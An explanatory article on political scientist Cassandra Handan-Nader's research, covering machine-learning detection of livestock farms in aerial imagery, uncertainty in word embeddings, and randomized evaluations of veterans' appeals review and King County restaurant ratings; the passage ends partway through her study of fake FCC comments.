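# Cassandra Handan-Nader on government algorithms and how to evaluate them

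## Who is Cassandra Handan-Nader, and did she write "Government by Algorithm"?

Cassandra Handan-Nader is a political scientist at New York University (NYU) who applies machine learning to the work of government agencies and tests whether their programmes achieve what officials want. She has trained a model to find large livestock farms in satellite images, helped to study how a federal board checks its decisions on veterans' benefits, and asked whether fake public comments threaten the making of regulations. Much of this work came out of Stanford University's Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab), which the law professor Daniel Ho directs. The lab works with government agencies on data and evaluation.

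Handan-Nader did not write "Government by Algorithm", the 2020 report on artificial intelligence in US federal agencies. It is easy to think she did, because researchers in her circle wrote it and it covers some of the same topics as her work.

In a CV dated 10 March, Handan-Nader (2026) lists an English degree from Stanford (2011), a master's in quantitative social science from Columbia (2012), and a Stanford doctorate in political science with a minor in computational and mathematical engineering (June 2024). She lists no law degree, although some of her papers are in law journals. Before the doctorate she freelanced as a data scientist in energy, health care and journalism, according to an earlier biography from Stanford RegLab. She was a research fellow at the lab from 2016 to 2018, when she designed and analysed evaluations of agency policy, and then a graduate fellow until 2024. Since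 September 2024 she has been an assistant professor in NYU's politics department, where she teaches the graduate machine learning course.

Her present research is mostly about party conflict. Her current Stanford RegLab biography lists the measurement of polarization in Congress first among her interests and regulatory uses of machine learning last. *Polarization and State Legislative Elections* (Handan-Nader, Myers and Hall, 2022) studies who runs for American state legislatures and who wins. It found that the pool of candidates had moved apart over recent decades, and that more extreme candidates had a modest advantage in contested primaries, double what it had been ten years earlier. In that version, the advantage of moderates in general elections had shrunk almost to nothing. With the 2022 elections added, that advantage has declined only somewhat, and moderates still do meaningfully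 better in contested general elections.

### Who wrote the report

*Government by Algorithm* (Engstrom, Ho and colleagues, 2020) is a survey of federal agencies' use of AI, written for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies agency procedure and recommends improvements. Its four lead authors, all trained as lawyers, are David Freeman Engstrom and Ho of Stanford, Catherine Sharkey of NYU, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then a California Supreme Court justice.

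Beyond the title page, "Government by Algorithm" credits the authors and contributors for each part in fifteen entries and lists six people who helped with the report as a whole. Handan-Nader is not named in any of these credits, including those for the chapters closest to her subjects. The chapter on public comments at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) is by Nitisha Baronia, Cuéllar, Engstrom and Ho, and the chapter on disability claims at the Social Security Administration is by Ho and Derin McLeod. Because the credits include people who helped with only one chapter, her absence is good evidence that she had no credited part in the report.

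Handan-Nader's CV and one of her book chapters also suggest that she did not write "Government by Algorithm". Her CV is thorough enough to list undergraduate prizes, but it does not list the report. *Deep Learning with Satellite Imagery to Enhance Environmental Enforcement*, a 2020 book chapter by Handan-Nader, Ho and Liu, cites the project under an earlier title, "Administering by Algorithm", and credits it to Cuéllar, Engstrom, Ho and Sharkey.

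The confusion likely comes from her work with Ho, who co-authored eight of the thirteen articles in her CV. She was also a fellow at his lab when the report came out, and she is now at NYU, which the report's cover lists as Sharkey's university. These connections don't make the report's arguments hers, including its proposal that agencies set aside a random sample of cases for people to decide, as a check on their software.

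Handan-Nader's own views on AI in government are harder to establish. She lists articles, one book chapter and three public datasets, but no policy essays or testimony, and she seems to have given no interviews on the subject. In 2025 she took part in a session of short talks at NYU on AI's impact on research and society, and she belongs to a faculty group there on generative-AI literacy, but neither is a published statement of her views. Readers have to infer those from her studies, with some care, because most are joint work. The 2023 article on fake comments is the only one of her papers on government agencies that she wrote alone.

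### What agencies do, and what a model can do for them

Congress writes many laws in general terms and leaves agencies to apply them. Three kinds of agency work matter for her studies. Enforcement means finding people and firms that break the rules and making them comply. No agency can inspect everyone, so much of the job is choosing where to look. Adjudication means deciding individual cases, such as whether one veteran qualifies for a disability benefit. Rulemaking means writing regulations, which an agency does by publishing a proposal, taking public comments, and issuing a final rule.

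Agencies use software differently in enforcement, adjudication and rulemaking. Engstrom and colleagues describe predictive tools that help the Internal Revenue Service pick enforcement targets, and a Social Security Administration system for correcting errors in decisions. Agencies also use software to analyse comments on proposed rules. Handan-Nader's livestock farm study is about enforcement, her work on veterans' appeals is about adjudication, and her study of fake comments is about rulemaking.

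Most of these tools learn from labelled examples. Handan-Nader and colleagues describe, for example, a Canadian monitoring system that picks out suspected oil spills in satellite images and passes them to surveillance aircraft. Prosecutors have used the evidence in court. To train a model for a job like this, people first label a large number of images "spill" or "no spill". The model gives each image a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image shows a spill. At first these estimates are close to useless. A training program compares each one with the human label, adjusts the model's internal weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over the whole collection many times.

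The older approach was to write the rules by hand. Handan-Nader and colleagues describe a Canadian system from the 1980s for analysing satellite images, which took about eight years to develop and had more than a million lines of code. Training a model on labelled examples avoids most of that work, but the model then depends on the accuracy of the labels. If the labellers confused algae with oil, the model will learn to confuse them too.

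The model's builders test it on labelled images that they kept out of its training. The two figures that usually matter are the share of real spills the model catches and the share of its alarms that are real. An agency can nearly always improve one figure while worsening the other by changing how high the model's score has to be before it raises an alarm. The right balance depends on how bad a missed spill is compared with a wasted flight.

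### Accuracy is not effect

If a coast guard has a model that catches 95 of every 100 spills, that rate measures how well the model detects spills in images, not whether the sea is any cleaner. Patrol crews may already have known about most of those spills, or aircraft may arrive too late to identify the ship. Captains who learn of the system may dump their oil somewhere else. The effect of using the model is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it, and nobody can observe both for the same stretch of water.

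Researchers therefore need a comparison, and the cleanest is a randomized one. For example, the coast guard could turn the system on in randomly chosen patrol districts, carry on as before in the others, and later count the spills in both groups. Because the districts were chosen at random, a difference larger than chance would usually produce is probably due to the system. Sometimes an agency has already assigned cases by lottery for its own reasons, and researchers can use that instead.

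Handan-Nader and colleagues make this distinction themselves near the end of their chapter. They think deep learning (neural networks with many layers) cannot replace the statistical methods used to estimate causal effects. They point out that the question in environmental enforcement is often whether a particular actor caused harm, or whether the detection system and the extra warning letters and inspections it leads to are worth their cost. Knowing that a classifier is accurate is not enough to answer either question. They want systems that rely on such images to be "piloted, tested, and evaluated".

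The chapter is less careful about this in its opening pages. The three authors cite a satellite study that found a 43% drop in nitrogen dioxide in Beijing around the 2008 Olympics, and they treat the drop as proof that China's emission curbs worked. The satellite measured the drop, but crediting the curbs with it also requires an estimate of what the air would have been like that summer without them, given the weather and whatever else was changing in the city. This is a small slip in a survey of other people's work.

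### Her work on language data

An accuracy figure also has a margin of error, as does anything else measured with a model. Handan-Nader worked on this problem for text in two 2024 papers with Ho and the RegLab researcher Andrea Vallebueno.

One of them, *Corpus Enigmas and Contradictory Linguistics* (Henderson, Ho and colleagues, 2024), examines corpus linguistics, a method of searching large collections of old writing to find out what words meant. Some American judges and scholars hold that a legal text means what the public would have understood by it when it became law, and a number of them now use this method to find that meaning. The paper found that the method, which its supporters present as rigorous and transparent, can bring in, without disclosure, sources that the same judges reject in principle. A judge who objects to using foreign law to interpret American law may be relying on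 documents about foreign law. A textualist, who thinks courts should go by the words of a statute and disregard what legislators said while debating it, may be counting words from those debates. The writing may also reflect how elites used a word rather than how ordinary people did.

Henderson and colleagues used the word "income" in the Sixteenth Amendment, the constitutional basis of the federal income tax, as their test case. Other scholars had studied its original meaning in the Corpus of Historical American English, a standard collection of American texts. Henderson and colleagues released their code and a sample of 131 documents from that collection, which they had classified by hand as discussing foreign law or foreign settings, or American legislative history. The sample shows that the collection contains such material, but it does not by itself show how far the material shifts the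 apparent meaning of "income". Henderson and colleagues also show that results can change with the researcher's modelling choices, and they expect this problem to get worse as the method incorporates machine learning. They recommend that courts be stricter about admitting such evidence and give the opposing side the chance to test it.

The other paper, *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* by Vallebueno, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2024), uses the same collection and is more mathematical. It works out the uncertainty in word embeddings produced by GloVe, one of the most widely used embedding models. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, in this case 300, so that words used in similar contexts are close together. Social scientists use the distances between words to study topics such as ethnic stereotypes in old newspapers, but they have mostly treated the positions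 as exact, even for words that rarely appear in the text the model learned from.

GloVe starts from a table of counts, where Xᵢⱼ is the number of times word j appears near word i, with closer appearances counting for more. It then looks for numbers that reproduce the table:

wᵢ · vⱼ + bᵢ + cⱼ ≈ log Xᵢⱼ

Here wᵢ is the embedding of word i, vⱼ is a second vector that describes word j as a neighbour, and b and c are constants. Finding all of these at once is a hard problem with no ready formula for the error. The paper's central step is to hold v, b and c fixed at their best values. What remains for each word is an ordinary weighted regression, and statisticians have long known how to compute the uncertainty of a regression:

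Var(wᵢ) = σᵢ² [ Σⱼ f(Xᵢⱼ) vⱼvⱼᵀ ]⁻¹

σᵢ² measures how badly the fitted numbers miss the real counts for word i, and f is a weight that keeps very rare and very common pairs from counting too much. Each additional neighbour adds to the sum in the brackets, which the formula inverts, so more data means less uncertainty. Common words like "she" therefore have well-determined positions, while a rare word like "rigs" could lie anywhere in a fairly wide region.

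This changes what a researcher can claim. When Vallebueno and colleagues ranked health-care occupations by their closeness to "doctor", they could not separate the top three statistically. The gap between "surgeon" and "dentist" had a p-value of 0.10, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. Their result most relevant to evaluating models came from a standard test in which GloVe judges how well pairs of words fit a relation, such as being opposites. GloVe scored above random guessing on all four relations they tried, but once they included the uncertainty, it was clearly better than guessing on only two.

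The method has significant limits. It works only for words that have more distinct neighbours than the embedding has numbers per word. In a smaller collection of *New York Times* articles, it covered 96% of words at 50 numbers per word but only 36% at 300. It also doesn't account for other sources of uncertainty, such as which documents happened to be in the collection. It applies only to GloVe, although Vallebueno and colleagues note that large language models also represent words and passages as single points with no margin of error.

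## Can a model find the livestock farms that regulators have not mapped?

A model can find most of these farms, at least for poultry in North Carolina. In 2019 Handan-Nader and Ho published a model that located about 70% of the poultry sites that environmental groups had found there by hand, along with several hundred the groups had not found. It cut the number of images a person would need to check from more than a million to a few thousand. Other researchers have since mapped poultry barns across the country. But there is no public sign that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) or any state uses such a model to find farms.

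### Why there is no list

A concentrated animal feeding operation (CAFO) is a large farm that confines its animals. The threshold is 1,000 beef cattle, 2,500 pigs or 125,000 broiler chickens, according to a 2019 *Scientific American* article that Stanford Law School reposted. CAFOs produce some 13 to 25 times as much manure as people do, and the law does not require them to treat it.

EPA does not know where many of these farms are. The Clean Water Act requires a federal permit only for farms that discharge pollutants into US waterways, as Ho explained in Stanford News' *Stanford scholars show how machine learning can help environmental monitoring and enforcement*. A farm that merely could pollute may never appear in the agency's files. In their post *Deep learning to map concentrated animal feeding operations*, Ho and Handan-Nader also blame heavy litigation over EPA's authority to issue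 permits, which probably helped leave its data out of date. Robinson, Chugg and colleagues (2021), in *Mapping industrial poultry operations at scale with deep learning and aerial imagery*, cite an EPA estimate that nearly 60% of CAFOs hold no permit.

The Census of Agriculture doesn't fill the gap. It comes out every five years, depends on farmers answering a survey, and withholds results for small counties. It listed no poultry operation with more than 400 birds in Sussex County, Delaware, or Robeson County, North Carolina. Robinson and colleagues later detected thousands of poultry barns in each county. People can find farms by eye in aerial photographs, but one Iowa agency took more than three years to search the state this way.

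### Why older software failed

Most earlier software classified images one pixel at a time. A typical measure is the vegetation index

NDVI = (NIR − Red) / (NIR + Red)

where NIR and Red are the near-infrared and red light that the ground reflects. Values near +1 suggest dense leaves, values near 0 bare soil, and values near −1 water. Measures like this are good at separating fields from lakes. A livestock farm, however, is an arrangement of buildings, and no single pixel shows an arrangement.

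Handan-Nader and colleagues cite a study that compared known farm locations in North Carolina with the national land cover map. The map labelled 57% of the permitted CAFOs as cropland and another 27% as natural land such as forest. In 2004, EPA had tried to overcome this mislabelling in one part of Duplin County by combining pixel labels with hand measurements of the distance between hog barns and manure lagoons. A later team did better in the same area by grouping pixels into objects, but nobody had shown that its rules would work elsewhere.

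Handan-Nader and Ho instead used a convolutional neural network. Its early layers learn small filters that respond to simple patterns such as edges, and its later layers combine those patterns into larger shapes. The layout of the barns can therefore affect the result.

### How they trained the model

They started with free aerial photographs from the US Department of Agriculture, which cover the country about every three years. They cut North Carolina into 1,684,879 square tiles, each 299 pixels (about 300 metres) wide. A tile that size holds much of a typical farm and suited the ready-made image models they wanted to use.

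The farm locations came from the Environmental Working Group and Waterkeeper Alliance, two environmental groups that had searched the state by hand in 2013 and 2014. Because the photographs dated from 2014 to 2016, a team of undergraduates rechecked the locations. They produced just over 24,000 labelled images, and the researchers kept a quarter of these for testing.

The researchers set out to label every tile where the groups had recorded a farm, plus a random sample of the rest. Once they had good prototype models, they dropped tiles from that sample if the prototypes gave them a very low chance of containing a farm. This saved a lot of time, but a farm that both the groups and the prototypes had missed would probably never get a label, so the test could not count it as a miss.

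Training a network from nothing usually takes hundreds of thousands of images. Handan-Nader and Ho relied on transfer learning, which means they took a network that had already learned from a very large collection of ordinary photographs and retrained only its final layer. That layer calculates

P(farm) = exp(w₁ · h) / [exp(w₁ · h) + exp(w₀ · h)]

Here h is the list of features that the earlier layers extract from the image, w₁ holds the weights for "farm", and w₀ holds the weights for "no farm". Only these two sets of weights have to be learned from scratch, which takes far fewer examples.

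Farms appeared in only about one tile in 270, so a model that always predicted "no farm" would be right more than 99% of the time without finding any farms. The researchers therefore repeated the farm images in training until there were as many of them as images without farms. They also added "trick" images of things that look like barns from above, such as airplane hangars and mobile home parks.

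They built separate models for swine and poultry because a tile can contain both. A single three-class model would have had to split its probability between the two animals.

An inspector needs a location, and a score for a whole tile is too vague. For this they used class activation maps, which show the parts of an image that raised the score:

M(x, y) = Σₖ w₁ₖ hₖ(x, y)

In this formula, hₖ(x, y) is the strength of feature k at one point in the image. High values of M mark the farm's probable location. The software then centres a new tile there and scores that tile, which can also correct the animal type. In one example, the first tile cut off a farm's manure lagoon, and it was unclear whether the farm held pigs or poultry. With the lagoon in view, the swine score was higher.

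### What the model found, and what it missed

The poultry model had an AUC of 0.99 on image tiles that showed much of the farm. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model gives a random image with a farm a higher score than a random image without one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

This is less decisive than it sounds, because farms are so rare. If the model wrongly flagged just 1% of the tiles without farms, it would produce nearly 17,000 false alarms in North Carolina, where roughly 6,200 tiles contain a farm.

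The statewide results are more informative. The researchers checked the poultry model's 4,659 predicted sites by hand and found about 3,400 real farms (73%) and 1,260 false alarms.

This trade-off is good for an inspector, provided someone checks the photograph before driving out. Robinson and colleagues found that specialists needed about 90 seconds to label a square kilometre of imagery. At 90 seconds per site, checking the whole list would take about 116 hours, compared with roughly 3,500 hours to search the entire state by eye.

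The list included 70% of the poultry sites that the environmental groups had found. It also had 589 others, which added 15% to the groups' count. Handan-Nader and colleagues think the list probably had these extra sites because the photographs were newer than the groups' search. If so, the extra sites are good evidence that a model can keep a list current, but weaker evidence that it can find farms that careful people miss.

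Missing 30% of the sites is a serious weakness. Judging by the figures, the groups had found about 3,900 poultry sites, so the model missed nearly 1,200. An agency that inspected only farms on the model's list might never visit these, and the model would probably miss many of them again if it were rerun. To find them, the agency would still need complaints or random checks of land the model had not flagged.

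Handan-Nader and Ho also reported that people could find 95% of the state's known CAFOs by reviewing fewer than 10% of the images that the groups had tagged. The 95% and the 70% describe different ways of using the scores, so they don't conflict. To reach 95%, people would start with the highest-scoring images and work a long way down the ranking. The 70% comes from the finished list of poultry sites, which is equal to 0.28% of the state's tiles. If the groups' search covered every tile, 10% would be about 168,000 images, 36 times as many as the list. The researchers estimated the 95% from labelled test images, which they reweighted to resemble the whole state.

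The model was worse at measuring farms than at finding them. Its size estimates had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the number of barns, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. The estimates might help an agency decide where to look first, but they are too imprecise to show whether a farm is over a legal threshold, which in any case depends on the number of animals.

The researchers also tested whether the model could track change over time. They ran it on images from 2008 to 2016 of the area within 50 miles of a feed mill built in 2011. It identified which poultry farms had appeared after the mill with 97% accuracy. An agency could use the model this way to keep its records up to date, though the dates alone don't show that the mill caused the growth.

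### From one state to the whole country

Robinson and colleagues, a team from Microsoft and RegLab that did not include Handan-Nader, produced the first open national map of poultry CAFOs. They also retested the 2019 model on the Delmarva Peninsula, a poultry region on the east coast. It detected 94% of the farms there, and 71% of its detections were correct. But when the farms were not in the centre of the image, it detected only 54% of them.

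Their own method detects individual barns. A network trained on 5,280 Delmarva barns marks the pixels that belong to a barn, and the software joins them into shapes. It then removes any shape that crosses a road or has the wrong size or proportions for a poultry barn. Nationwide, these filters cut 7.1 million candidates to 360,857.

In ten California counties the method found 87% of the known poultry farms, and 83% of its detections were correct. The second figure is less certain, because it would drop to 19% if every detection outside the land that people had checked were false. Robinson and colleagues consider 19% an extreme lower bound. They found likely farms that the labellers had missed, but also false alarms in the desert around San Diego.

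Poultry farms are easier to find than other livestock farms because a few large companies set the standards for barns across the country. Hoque, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *CAFOSat*, assembled more than 45,000 images from 20 states that also cover swine, dairy and beef. They used the North Carolina labels to train a first model, which picked out likely farms for people to verify. Two newer networks trained on those labels alone recognized only 39% and 60% of the farms in the larger collection, no doubt partly because the labels include no cattle farms.

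Even with the new data, moving to unfamiliar places is hard. Hoque and colleagues trained nine models to identify the type of farm. These were right 88% to 95% of the time on images from familiar states, but only 49% to 64% of the time on a hand-checked set that included new states. (That set was harder in another way too, since it contained every image that an earlier model had rejected.)

*PRISM-CAFO* (Hoque, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) describes the same team's other system, which first detects barns, lagoons and feedlots and then uses the mix to identify the type of farm. In new areas, one version's F1 score, which combines the share of farms caught with the share of correct alarms, fell from 0.93 to 0.87 for swine and from 0.69 to 0.16 for beef. Success with chickens may therefore not carry over to a state with many feedlots.

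Mapping has also become easier to attempt. *Machine learning maps animal feeding operations to improve sustainability* (Johnson, 2025) describes a model that predicts whether feeding operations are present with 87% accuracy, without aerial images. In 2020 Handan-Nader and colleagues complained that few pretrained models for satellite images existed. Earth Genome's *Finding 5 billion chickens with human-in-the-loop AI model tuning via Earth Index* describes a search for CAFOs that uses simple classifiers on top of such a pretrained model.

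### Do regulators use it?

State environmental agencies apparently do not use AI to find livestock farms. Julia Henderson (2026), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Environmental Protection*, lists 48 current or possible uses of AI in these agencies, and none of them is a search for livestock farms. North Carolina's agency is listed for tasks such as summarizing public comments and collecting permit histories. The list is not exhaustive, so a state could have such a project that is missing from it.

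*An Assessment of EPA's Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (Goldberg and Maxwell, 2026) reviews the U.S. EPA's 2025 inventory of AI uses. The only high-impact use that EPA had deployed helps it choose which hazardous waste producers to inspect. Goldberg and Maxwell mention no tool for CAFOs, although some entries in the inventory are not public.

The nearest case is a 2023 trial in Wisconsin of another RegLab tool, and Handan-Nader had no part in it. The tool searches satellite images for manure on winter fields, mostly around large farms the state already knows about. Rothbacher, Rodolfa and colleagues sent 533 detections to the state's Department of Natural Resources, as they report in *Artificial Intelligence in Environmental Protection* (2025). Staff screened them at their desks, followed up 123, and confirmed manure at 64.

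Only 11 of the 64 cases were violations. Wisconsin bars CAFOs from most manure spreading in February and March, but 27 of the cases occurred before February and 23 involved farms too small for the ban. Complaints normally turn up only one or two such violations a year. Staff still doubted that the tool was worth adopting unless it could tell legal spreading from illegal. An environmental group that tested it at the same time was more enthusiastic because it wanted to document legal pollution as well as illegal.

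The trial supports the 2020 chapter's warning that an accurate detector may still not be worth its cost. Handan-Nader and colleagues also expected practical obstacles, because agencies have old software and databases and lack staff with the right skills, and some officials distrust satellite evidence. The work also depends on free public imagery, and the Department of Agriculture had considered charging for its photographs.

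Wisconsin staff told Rothbacher and colleagues that some farmers might also object to enforcement by AI and satellite, and that the agency relies on farmers' trust to get problems fixed. One reply is that people can review the images before anyone contacts a farm. In Wisconsin, only 12% of the original detections turned out to be manure, compared with about half of those that passed the desk review. Staff also thought the trial was useful for starting conversations with farms about the winter rules, and suggested repeating it every three to five years.

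Privacy is harder to settle. Handan-Nader and colleagues mention a town that passed an ordinance against using satellite imagery for "sweeps" in place of field inspections. The photographs in the North Carolina study are public, and at a metre per pixel they show barns far more clearly than people. This is a fair answer to someone who worries about being watched at home, but a weaker one to someone who thinks the government should have a reason to suspect a farm before examining it, because finding unknown farms with a model means examining everyone's land.

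## How does she test whether an agency's procedures work?

Handan-Nader compares cases that a procedure reached with similar cases it did not. Where an agency's practice allows, she relies on random assignment to make the two groups similar. With Ho and others, she found that a programme for checking decisions in veterans' cases did not reduce appeals, and that restaurant ratings in the Seattle area did not reduce food poisoning. Her study of fake comments on internet regulation could not use random assignment, so its conclusion is less secure. None of the three studies evaluates an AI system that an agency uses.

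### Checking veterans' appeals

A veteran who disagrees with the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) about a benefit can appeal to the Board of Veterans' Appeals. A veteran who loses there can go to a separate court, the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims, which can reverse the decision or send it back for the Board to redo. Another round adds delay, and disputed claims took an average of seven years to resolve, according to *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR).

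In 1998 the Board set up a quality review programme in which staff attorneys read a random 5–10% of draft decisions. When they found a legal error, they wrote the judge a memo so that the judge could fix it before the decision went out. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues treated this random selection as a natural experiment in *Quality review of mass adjudication* (2019).

Because a lottery chose the cases, the reviewed and unreviewed groups should have had about the same mix of difficult claims, careless judges and determined lawyers. If the Board had given the attorneys its hardest cases instead, the court might have sent back more of the reviewed decisions even if the reviews were helping.

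Across nearly 600,000 cases, the programme of reviewing decisions had no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals. A small study might be too imprecise to detect a benefit, but even a 5% sample of that many cases is nearly 30,000 reviewed decisions, enough to detect a fairly small one.

The comparison could still miss a benefit if judges wrote all their decisions more carefully because an attorney might read any of them, since reviewed and unreviewed cases would then have improved together. But the court kept sending back most of the decisions that veterans appealed, so any general improvement was probably small.

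### How the accuracy rate got in the way

The programme also produced an accuracy rate, the share of sampled drafts in which the attorneys found no error. For over a decade the Board told Congress and the public that this rate was between 91% and 95%. But the Board asked the same office to find errors and to supply the rate, which rose when the office found fewer. Ho and colleagues concluded from internal records that the programme's failure was "likely by design".

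When the VA's reviewing attorneys found no error in a decision and the veteran appealed, the court still sent it back nearly three-quarters of the time. *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, a SIEPR opinion piece by Ho and David Marcus, reports that the attorneys found defective explanations at one-sixth the rate that the court did in the same decisions.

The Board's rule for counting errors makes this gap harder to excuse. GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* records that the Board had followed advice from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, and agreed to count only errors likely to make the court reverse a decision or send it back. The court should therefore rarely have sent back a decision whose draft had no such errors.

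Gailmard, Ho and Krass (2025) wrote more harshly, in *Congressional Intervention in Agency Adjudication*, that the Board's programme was manipulated to manufacture high accuracy rates. The court outcomes are good evidence that the rate was misleading, but they can't show what officials intended. For that, the researchers had to rely on interviews and internal documents. David Ames, who co-wrote the 2019 study, had also run the quality review office and already suspected that its work was not helping veterans. That is less of a worry for the main result, because cases were selected for review at random.

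The companion article, *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2020), builds a wider legal argument on the finding. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before officials could cut off someone's welfare benefits. The hope was that court-like rights would make agencies' decisions more accurate. Many agencies still make a lot of mistakes, and some scholars now put more faith in internal management, such as quality review. Ames and colleagues argue that neither approach is enough alone. They propose combining outside intervention, oversight by the people affected and internal management, with specific reforms based on a pilot that Ames had designed at the Board. The article traces the history of quality assurance at three agencies but tests its effect at only one, so it gives better evidence of what went wrong at the Board than of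 whether the remedy would work elsewhere.

ACUS's *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (2021) recommends that agencies periodically check whether their quality programmes achieve their goals. It also suggests that agencies consider AI tools to help reviewers find errors, provided the tools do not replace the reviewers' judgement. It draws on a report by Ho, Marcus and Gerald Ray, which Handan-Nader did not co-write.

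ACUS warns that choosing cases for review at random can waste reviewers' time on cases with nothing wrong. Targeting suspicious cases would catch more errors per hour, but an agency that did only this would lose the comparison that revealed the flaws in the Board's programme. "Government by Algorithm" proposed keeping a random sample of cases for people to decide so that agencies could make this kind of comparison. ACUS suggests combining random and targeted selection, which keeps the comparison possible.

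### What the Board has changed

In November 2023, GAO official Elizabeth Curda told a House subcommittee that the Board's quality programme still had serious gaps. Her testimony, *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023), cites the 2019 study and reports that the court had sent back about 80% of the Board decisions that veterans appealed over the previous three fiscal years, often because the Board had not adequately explained its findings.

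The 80% figure covers only decisions that veterans appealed to the court, so it isn't the error rate for all Board decisions. The Board told GAO that more than 92% of its decisions never reach the court. If the court sends back 80% of the other 8%, that is about 6% of all decisions, which would fit a 94% accuracy rate quite well. Some veterans with a good case presumably never appeal, though, so the true error rate could be much higher. The one-sixth figure is better evidence against the Board because it compares the attorneys with the court on the same decisions.

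Curda also found that one official calculated the accuracy rate and nobody checked the work. The Board had lost the original data for two of the four years GAO examined, so GAO could not verify those rates. Reviewers recorded only errors they considered "undebatable". Judges could ignore the memos, and the Board did not track whether they fixed anything. If that was also true before 2017, it may partly explain why the reviews had so little effect.

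GAO made four recommendations, and the Board rejected the one to study whether its judges decide similar cases consistently. It argued that judges must be independent and that most returned cases come from agreements between the parties' lawyers, not from rulings by the court's judges. Only one or two dozen appeals a year end in an outright reversal. That is a fair reason not to treat every returned case as a mistake, but court officials told GAO that these agreements generally involve VA acknowledging an error or a need for more information. Studying consistency also doesn't require any judge to change a decision.

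The Board has since fixed much of its record-keeping. According to the status notes in GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), which run to July 2025, the Board adopted written procedures in December 2024 and renamed the accuracy rate a "quality assurance rate". A budget official now certifies the calculation. Judges have ten days to say whether they will correct an error, and Board officials report that most agree to. GAO has closed two recommendations, but the ones on consistency and on finding the causes of common errors are still open.

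These changes make the number more trustworthy, but they don't show that decisions have improved. A judge's promise to correct a draft is weaker evidence of improvement than a drop in the number of decisions the court returns. CCK Law's *Seven Years of the Appeals Modernization Act*, by a former Board judge, uses data up to fiscal 2025 and finds that the court still returns about 80% of the decisions it reviews. The Board could easily repeat the 2019 comparison because it still picks its sample at random.

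### Restaurant ratings in King County

The Board had been running its lottery for years before the researchers arrived, but in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, they had to persuade officials to hold one. The county planned to post food safety ratings at restaurant entrances in 2017. Earlier non-randomized research had credited a similar scheme in Los Angeles with a 20% fall in hospital stays for food poisoning.

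Officials can rarely trace an illness to a restaurant, which made it hard to test the ratings by giving them to some restaurants and not others. Of 3,280 complaints between 2011 and 2016, laboratory tests linked only 21 to a King County restaurant. The county also insisted on extending the ratings to every area by the end of 2017 and had almost no money for an evaluation.

Handan-Nader, Ho and Elias (2020), in *Feasible Policy Evaluation by Design*, solved this with a stepped-wedge trial, in which every group gets the programme but chance decides the order. Four regions started in successive quarters of 2017. In the second quarter, for example, two regions had ratings and two were still waiting, so the researchers could compare them. They estimated

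Yᵢⱼ = αᵢ + βⱼ + θTᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Yᵢⱼ is the illness rate in region i in quarter j. The term αᵢ allows for regions that always have more illness, and βⱼ for quarters when illness is higher everywhere. Tᵢⱼ is 1 once a region has ratings and 0 before that, so θ is the effect of the ratings. εᵢⱼ is the variation that the other terms don't explain.

With only four regions, one local outbreak could distort the result, so the researchers wrote a program that grouped neighbouring zip codes into regions with similar histories of illness. They kept the five best maps, each of which allowed 24 starting orders, and drew one of these 120 plans at random in December 2016.

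To judge the result, they calculated θ for each of the 120 plans the draw could have produced and compared the real estimate with the rest. If ratings do nothing, the real estimate should look typical. In simulations, the usual statistical method raised a false alarm 25% of the time instead of the intended 5%. The new method did so 4% of the time. With the final maps, it would detect a 20% fall in illness 85% of the time.

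Reported cases of illness rose by 0.15 per 10,000 people, or 14%, but this could easily be chance, because about 90% of the possible plans would have given a result at least as favourable to the ratings. Hospital stays hardly changed. At the optimistic end of the margin of error, ratings would have cut reported illnesses by 7% and hospital stays by 11%, so a drop as large as the one in Los Angeles is very unlikely.

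Independent inspectors, whose visits had no consequences for restaurants, saw no clear change in food handling either. The county's inspectors recorded far fewer of the serious violations that counted towards a rating, but about as many minor ones as before. Handan-Nader and colleagues think these inspectors had become reluctant to write up serious problems. Anyone who judged the scheme by the county's records would have thought kitchens were getting cleaner. The Board's accuracy rate had a similar flaw, because the people producing it also had a reason to record fewer problems.

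The one encouraging result was a small rise in outbreaks that the county traced through complaints (p = 0.03). Ratings may have prompted more people to report food poisoning. But the researchers tested several outcomes, and the rise came mostly from the first region, where contaminated shellfish had caused outbreaks that quarter.

The trial could also have missed a slow improvement, because every region had ratings by the last quarter of 2017, which left only nine months in which some regions had them and others did not. The county's scheme differs from most because it averages several inspections and adjusts for how strict each inspector is. The result is strong evidence against a quick, large benefit in King County, and weaker evidence about ratings elsewhere.

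### Fake comments on net neutrality

Net neutrality rules require internet providers to treat all traffic alike. When the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its rules in 2017, it received nearly 24 million comments, many of them fake. Handan-Nader (2022), in *Do fake online comments pose a threat to regulatory policymaking?*, asked whether the flood had hidden useful information from the regulators. (The article came out online in 2022 and in print in 2023.)

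She needed a way to find relevant passages in far more text than anyone could read. She took 79 passages in which the FCC had asked for comments and used each as a search query. The first step was a keyword search, for which she has released the data needed to run BM25, a standard ranking formula:

score(d, q) = Σₜ IDF(t) · f(t, d) · (k + 1) / [f(t, d) + k(1 − b + b · L/L̄)]

t stands for each search phrase in query q, and f(t, d) is the number of times it appears on page d. IDF(t) is larger for phrases that few pages contain. L is the length of the page, and L̄ is the average page length. The constant k limits how much a page gains by repeating a phrase, and b controls the penalty for long pages. A page that uses a rare phrase like "paid prioritization" several times will therefore rank above one that uses "the internet" a hundred times.

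A keyword search is fast, but it misses pages that make the same point in different words. The second step used a neural language model, which can compare passages by meaning. Such models are slow, so two-step searches usually run them only on the first step's results.

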